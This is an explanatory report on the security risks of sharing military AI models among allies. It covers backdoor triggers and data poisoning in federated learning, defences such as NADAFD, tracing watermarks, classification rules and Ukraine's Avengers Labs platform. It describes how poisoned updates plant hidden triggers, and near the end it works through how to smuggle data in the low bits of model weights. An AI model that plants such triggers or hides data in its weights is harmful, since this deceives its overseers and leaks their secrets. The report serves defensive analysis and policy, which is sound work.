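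The most worrying result is a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The model works normally until an input contains a certain pattern, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose. A detector might recognise every tank in a test but label any tank with a particular marking as a truck. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this because the test images don't contain the marking. A recipient also can't find a trigger by reading millions of weights.

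The file that contains a model can be dangerous too. Some common formats can include instructions that run when someone opens the file, so a shared model could install spyware on an ally's computer. Recipients can open new files on an isolated machine and insist on formats that store only numbers, but neither precaution protects them from a trigger in the weights.

Military researchers recognised the threat of poisoning early. *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems* (Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty, 2019) examines attacks on coalitions that train without a central server. DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* describes work in the same US-UK programme showing that one participant could insert a targeted error into a joint model while remaining hard to detect.

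The programme also proposed a defence that keeps only the largest values in each update and limits the update's length. If the limit is C and *n* partners have equal influence, one partner can move the average by at most C/*n* in each round. This leaves an attacker very little influence among 600 participants, but in a coalition of three, each partner still controls a third of the result. The programme rated the work at readiness level 3, an early laboratory stage.

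### A defence for joint radar recognition

Hidden triggers are particularly hard to find in radar images because they can resemble speckle, the natural graininess of radar. Defences designed for photographs may also wrongly flag an honest partner's update as an attack because of the effects of speckle. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NADAFD, a defence developed for this problem.

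The server checks the partners' updates for unusual differences between them. It then creates training examples with realistic speckle and suspicious patterns, and the partners train on these to make the model more resistant. The server also scores each partner on how sharply its updates and its model's answers change between rounds, and reduces or removes the influence of partners with erratic scores.

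The researchers tested the defence with ten simulated participants on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of vehicle, mostly military, and on radar images of ships. The table shows how often the trigger worked when attackers poisoned their data in every round and participants had different mixes of targets.

| Method | Vehicles | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 98.3% | 99.0% |
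| Median of the updates | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Lockdown, a recent general defence | 26.5% | 29.1% |
| NADAFD | 9.3% | 11.2% |

The NADAFD defence didn't reduce accuracy on normal images. Without an attack, the vehicle model was 95.05% accurate with NADAFD and 94.97% with ordinary averaging. When 30% of participants attacked in every round, it was 92.2% accurate with the defence and 89.4% without it.

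A simpler defence is to use the median, or middle value, of the partners' updates for each weight. If three partners send 0.1, 0.2 and 5, the average is about 1.8 but the median is 0.2. With two partners, the median is the same as the average, so it gives no protection.

NADAFD is much better, but a trigger that works 9% of the time could still be useful to an enemy with many vehicles to hide. The defence might also penalise honest allies. If a partner started using a new radar halfway through training, its updates could change sharply from one round to the next, and the defence could reduce its influence just when its data became most valuable.

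### Inspecting hidden updates

Hou and colleagues' server has to read every update, which secure aggregation prevents. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that when updates are hidden, an attacker can submit any values. The server may lack suitable data to test the result, and a well-made trigger is hard to find with ordinary tests anyway. A coalition therefore has to balance the risk of the server spying on members against the risk of a member sabotaging the model.

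*SAFELearning* proposes a way to detect triggers while keeping secure aggregation. One general approach is to combine the updates in groups and inspect each group's total. Ten partners could form two groups of five, for instance, and an unusual total would show which group to investigate. Three partners can't do this, because dividing them would leave one alone in a group, and that group's total would reveal the partner's update.

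Another compromise is for each partner to prove that its update meets certain conditions, such as a maximum length, without revealing the update. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* treats both such checks on dishonest participants and a way to verify that the server added up the updates correctly as necessary for strong secure aggregation. A length limit would catch a crude attack, but a small update can still help plant a trigger, especially over many rounds.

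The partners could also run an inspection program inside protected hardware. The program would read every update and report only whether it found a problem, and attestation would let each ally check that the hardware was running the agreed program. A defence like NADAFD could then work without showing the updates to the server's operator. However, an operator who broke the hardware's protection would see all of the updates.

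### Tracing a leaked model

Every partner in a coalition usually receives the same weights, so if a copy leaks, nobody can tell whose it was. A tracing watermark solves this by making each partner's copy slightly different. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, describe a method called TraMark, which works in three steps:

1. The partners train normally for the first half of the rounds. The server then sets aside the 1% of weights closest to zero, which matter least to the model.
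2. In later rounds, the server averages the other 99% as usual but keeps each partner's own values for the 1%. It trains those weights to give a particular answer to images unrelated to the model's task, such as handwritten digits, and uses a different digit for each partner.
3. If the server's operator finds a suspicious model, it submits the digits and sees which one the model has learned. It doesn't need access to the weights.

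In tests with ten participants, the server traced 99.58% of models to the right participant, and average accuracy fell by 0.54 percentage points. The watermarks survived moderate pruning (removing small weights) and 30 more passes of training on a participant's own data. *EmbTracker* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by hiding the watermark in the numbers that represent words.

Watermarks could discourage partners from passing a model on, though they don't prevent leaks. If an enemy obtained a copy, the watermark would also show whose it was, but not whether that partner had leaked it or lost it in a crashed drone. Partners who compared their copies could see which weights differed, which might help them remove the watermarks.

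TraMark also needs a trustworthy server operator, because the operator has access to every watermark and a dishonest one could leak an ally's copy and blame the ally. Oak Ridge National Laboratory presents TraMark as a complement to GDPFed, its method for partners with different privacy requirements. But TraMark's server receives each partner's update directly, while GDPFed uses secure aggregation to hide individual updates. In principle, the partners could hide their updates to the 99% of weights that the server averages and reveal only those to the remaining 1%.

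This kind of watermark works the same way as a hidden trigger, since it makes the model give a chosen answer to a special input. Allies that use one must let the server's operator put hidden behaviour into their models, and a partner that scans its copy for sabotage may find the watermark and have to decide whether it is harmless.

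## How governments decide which data and models allies may receive

Noise, encryption and watermarks can limit the harm from sharing a model, but officials still have to decide whether an ally may receive it. They rely on classification and release rules written mainly for documents, and those rules are hard to apply to weights.

### Why markings suit documents better than weights

A classification level such as Secret reflects how much harm disclosure could cause. A release marking limits which countries may receive the information, regardless of their officials' clearances. Americans mark material NOFORN if no foreigner may see it, or REL TO followed by the countries that may see it. The Australian marking AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) restricts material to Australian personnel.

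US authors mark each paragraph of a classified document with its own classification. If two paragraphs of a ten-paragraph report describe a secret radar, an officer can delete them and send an ally the other eight. The ally may guess that something is missing but can't read the deleted text.

Once federated averaging has combined two allies' values for a weight, an officer can't redact one ally's contribution as they could in a document, because no part of the result belongs to either ally alone. The only sure way to remove a set of images from a model is to retrain it without them, because editing the finished weights can leave traces of them.

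One cautious rule would be to give a model the strictest marking of anything in its training data. If Rᵢ is the set of countries that may receive data source i, then

R(model) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

where ∩ means the countries that appear in both sets. If Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States may all receive one source, but only the last two may receive another, the model can go only to the United Kingdom and the United States. If Australia trains on AUSTEO recordings and the United States on NOFORN ones, no country is in both sets. Neither ally could then receive the model they had trained together, although partners use federated learning precisely because they can't exchange such data.

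A rule that treated weights as new, unmarked information would ignore everything an attacker can infer from them. Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classified information, leans towards caution for text by requiring anyone who paraphrases classified information or puts it into a new form to carry over the source's markings. It is much less obvious that weights trained on classified images are those images in a new form.

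Under the order, harmless items can also become sensitive in combination. This matters for models because training combines thousands of records. An ally might approve releasing every image in a training set but still not want anyone to learn that only 2% of them show the Arctic.

### Does a restriction cover what a model can do?

The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, published in September 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which Australia uses years of AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) intelligence to improve a defence model. The original files stay marked and restricted, but the model may now be better at identifying an adversary's submarine or interpreting satellite images, and it isn't clear whether AUSTEO applies to that improvement. The article argues that markings can't settle who controls what a model learned to do from secret information.

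The example raises two separate problems. The first is confidentiality, because a recipient might work out from the weights what Australia recorded and how. Australia can test for this, at least partly, with the attacks that researchers have developed. The second is control. Even if the weights revealed nothing about the recordings, Australia might not want to give away a better submarine detector, or might want something in return. Differential privacy and sensor removal don't help with control, because they are meant to preserve the model's performance.

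Ownership is also harder to divide. In the Lowy Institute's example, an Australian application might combine an American base model with Australian classified data and local servers. The American developer, which is mainly subject to US law, would supply updates. Developers may replace the base model within months, so officials who approved one version would know little about the next, which might leak more data or have more capabilities.

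The article doesn't examine particular security rules in detail, so its remark that they barely address control of the resulting performance is a commentator's judgement rather than a legal finding. Its distinction between a secret and the capability that comes from it is still useful, because an official could approve sharing one and refuse to share the other.

### US guidance on classified data and AI

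The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) sets US standards for marking and protecting classified information. In Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to environments not accredited for such information. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

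The notice's restriction on outside infrastructure would matter to a coalition if an ally hosted the training server. A US agency would at least have to address the restriction before sending classified images there. In federated learning, the images would stay on the agency's own computers and the agency would send only weights. It is unclear from the notice whether those weights count as classified information, and therefore whether the agency could send them.

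ISOO divides AI systems into three types:

- An open system takes in new information and may change its outputs or internal parameters as a result.
- A closed system stays the same after deployment unless its developers or administrators change it.
- An asymmetric system takes in outside information but doesn't use or pass on what users enter beyond a set boundary.

These categories describe how information moves while people use a system, so they are a poor guide to what the weights already contain. A detector that an agency trained on secret images and then froze would be a closed system, yet membership and property inference attacks work on frozen models. A joint model would resemble an open system during federated training and a closed one afterwards, although the same partners' data would shape its weights in both cases.

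ISOO acknowledges that AI often advances faster than officials can write guidance. It advises agencies to consult their classification staff, information officers and security specialists together before allowing classified information on an AI system, and to update their policies. This advice also makes sense for model releases, because someone who understands classification markings may know nothing about shadow models.

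### Users with different clearances

The same difficulty arises inside a single government. Suppose an agency trains a language model on satellite image captions and on reports from human informants. If an analyst cleared to see only the captions asks about an airbase, and the model repeats a detail that only an informant could have known, the analyst has received restricted information without opening a restricted file.

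This concern is practical because governments want models trained on their own data. Si Hammond of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, quoted by Sandia Lab News, says the agency will need to train and repeatedly retrain models on its classified datasets. The Lowy Institute notes that an agreement between the US Department of Defense and the AI developer Anthropic provided for prototypes fine-tuned on defence data.

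An agency can avoid part of the problem by keeping documents out of the weights. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which works to modernise the alliance's forces, describes an assistant called AIDA that runs on NATO's classified network. When a user asks a question, AIDA searches hundreds of thousands of files with different classifications, bases its answer on what it finds and cites the sources. Such a system can check the user's clearance before it opens each file, and can stop using a file as soon as an official changes its marking. A model trained on the same files can't do either, because every user queries the same weights.

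Retrieval works well for reports but doesn't train a drone's model to recognise a tank. To do that, a developer could train a base model on widely releasable data, then train separate LoRA adapters, the small sets of additional weights described earlier, on restricted data. Each user or ally would receive only the adapters it was allowed to have. The adapters would need their own protection because each would concentrate what the model had learned from the most sensitive data.

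Strict rules also have drawbacks. In November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, reportedly said that outdated security policies were holding back NATO's use of AI by limiting how allies share classified information. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) cites the outlet Rapporteur for these remarks. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in portraying NATO as dysfunctional, so the remarks need a better source. The article also reports that Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said in May that differences between members' AI regulations made it harder for their geospatial intelligence systems to work together.

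### Sending files to an ally

Governments usually share secrets by approving particular information for a particular recipient. In August 2026, for example, Britain agreed to let the missile manufacturer MBDA release classified information about the SCALP missile's British components so that Ukraine could set up assembly lines. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* announced this alongside an AI agreement. Officials approving such a release can read the material, remove what Ukraine doesn't need and keep a list of what they sent.

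Under a June 2025 agreement, Ukrainian front-line data sets were to feed into British production lines so that firms could design and build drones faster, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). A government that shares data this way can't take back the copies, even if a better method of analysis later reveals more about its sensors.

### Training on Ukraine's platform

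Ukraine's defence ministry now lets approved companies train models for drones and other unmanned systems on its Avengers Labs platform, without giving them copies of the data. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a collection of 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA, the country's battle-management system. A detector trained on this collection processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time.

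Germany reached an agreement with Ukraine first. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Ukraine said it would give German partners access to data from DELTA and other military systems to train AI. On 24 August, Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to the Avengers Labs platform itself, so it is unclear whether German partners receive files or work inside a Ukrainian system. *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Denmark signed a letter of intent in November that includes access to the platform.

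Up to 12 British companies will train and test their own models inside the Ukrainian ministry's secure environment. The ministry has ruled out downloading the data or transferring it outside that environment, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry also removes identifying information and delays the data's release to protect people who are still fighting. A delay protects a drone crew that has since moved, but it does less to protect information about the sensors, because a camera's resolution and noise pattern change little over months.

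Ukrainian law supports the ban on copying. Resolution 310, which the cabinet adopted in March 2026, prohibits direct access that would let a participant extract, copy or transfer the ministry's content, according to the law firm Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Each company must sign an agreement that sets out where and for how long it may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor it, whether it may bring in subcontractors and what happens if it breaks the rules. Foreign defence authorities can join under a treaty or an access agreement.

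The public texts are much less clear about who keeps the trained models. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which both leaders signed, promises to respect each country's sovereignty over its data and to extend the results to trusted allies "by mutual agreement". It isn't legally binding and doesn't say who owns the models. The contract terms that Asters lists don't cover ownership of trained models either, although a separate Ukrainian policy from April advises parties to settle who owns the results of defence research.

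Some results will have to leave the platform, because a drone can't use a model that stays on a server in another country. Three developments tested on the platform are already in use on the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukraine can control such exports. Resolution 310 counts AI models developed in the project as military goods, and Asters notes that international transfers still require approval under export controls. But export officials can assess only the risks they know to look for, and a model may reveal facts about the 5 million frames that nobody has tested for.

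A company that brings its own training program could also smuggle data out in the least significant bits of the weights, as the Sandia talk described. Suppose a detector has 11 million weights, each stored in 32 bits. Replacing the last 8 bits of each weight would change its value by about 0.003% at most, which would hardly affect accuracy. The replaced bits could hold 11 megabytes of hidden data, enough for about 110 compressed images of 100 kilobytes each. A licensed company has little reason to risk its access for so few images, but a spy who had broken into the company might try it. The platform's operators could inspect the code before running it, and could round the weights to 16 bits before export, which would erase the hidden data.

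### The laboratories' memorandum

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories behind the Chandler language model rely on a single memorandum of understanding, signed by the heads of their advanced computing programmes. It covers how each laboratory manages its data and how weights pass between them. According to Sandia Lab News, this agreement made it possible for the laboratories to share weights.

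A standing agreement suits federated learning because the partners exchange weights often. In the laboratories' public test, three partners over eight rounds would have sent 24 updates. If a release officer had to approve each one, and each approval took a week, the 28-hour training run would take months. The officer would also learn little from reading an update, so it makes more sense to approve the procedure, the participants and the data in advance.

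The memorandum is a weaker precedent for an international coalition because all three laboratories work for the same US agency, under the same national secrecy laws. Two countries would have to agree on whose rules applied to the averaged weights, and one of them might later share the model with a country the other didn't trust.

| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | What the owner can control | What remains difficult |
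|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file transfer | Copies of approved files | Which files and passages to send | The owner can't recall copies or foresee later analysis |
| Ukraine's platform | Permission to train on data it can't download | Who trains, for how long, and which models leave | Exported models may reveal facts about the data |
| The laboratories' memorandum | Weights trained on every partner's data | Which data each partner uses and how weights move | Partners can study the weights, and countries may have conflicting rules |

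Vetting for Ukraine's platform concentrates on the recipient. The ministry checks whether a company's owners or managers have links to Russia, whether it does business there and whether it is under sanctions. These checks reduce the chance that a company deliberately passes a model to an enemy, but they can't be used to assess what an enemy would learn from a model that a trustworthy company lost.

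### What a release officer would need to know

An officer deciding whether to share a model needs information about both the recipient and the weights. The table lists the main questions and the risks that prompt them.

| Question | Risk | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Has every owner of the training data approved this recipient? | One ally's secrets may reach a country it never agreed to share them with | A list of all training sets and their markings |
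| What can someone read directly from the file? | Wavelength bands, pixel averages and target names may be visible | An inspection of the file by a specialist |
| Which facts about sensors or coverage are secret? | Property inference may reveal them | Shadow models trained with and without the secret sensor's data |
| Which records would expose a source or site? | Membership inference may confirm them, and a language model may repeat them | Membership tests and attempts to extract text |
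| Will the recipient hold the weights or only see answers? | A partner with the weights can query the model without limit | The terms of access |
| Which other versions has the recipient seen? | Comparing versions may reveal what the owner added | A record of earlier releases and updates |
| Where will the model run, and who else may receive it? | An enemy may capture it, or an ally may pass it on | Limits on deployment and transfer, and a tracing watermark |
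| Who supplied the training code? | The code may hide data in the weights | A review of the code before training |

The officer can answer several of these questions from records, if those records exist. Testing for secret sensors takes much more work and produces probabilities instead of a yes or no.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Australia wants to give its allies a model that recognises submarines by sound. Australia has 20,000 recordings that the allies may receive and 300 AUSTEO recordings of a new submarine from a secret seabed sensor. A model trained on all the recordings detects the new submarine in 80% of tests, compared with 50% for one trained without the AUSTEO recordings.

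Australian specialists then attack their own model with shadow models. The attack detects the secret sensor's data 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. If an ally already thought there was a 10% chance that such a sensor existed, a positive result would raise that to

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 40%

The officer now has to decide whether 30 percentage points of accuracy are worth that risk. A blanket AUSTEO marking would have prevented the release without anyone measuring either number. But the 40% applies only to the attack the specialists tried, and the allies could still have the weights when someone invents a better attack.

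Australia could instead send its allies the version trained without the AUSTEO recordings and keep the better one for itself. But if it sent the better version a year later, the allies could compare the two and see that Australia had acquired new recordings of that submarine.

Australia could instead keep the better model on its own server and let the allies submit recordings for analysis. That would protect the weights, but the allies would have to send Australia their recordings, which carry traces of their sensors. A patrol aircraft without a reliable link couldn't use the model.
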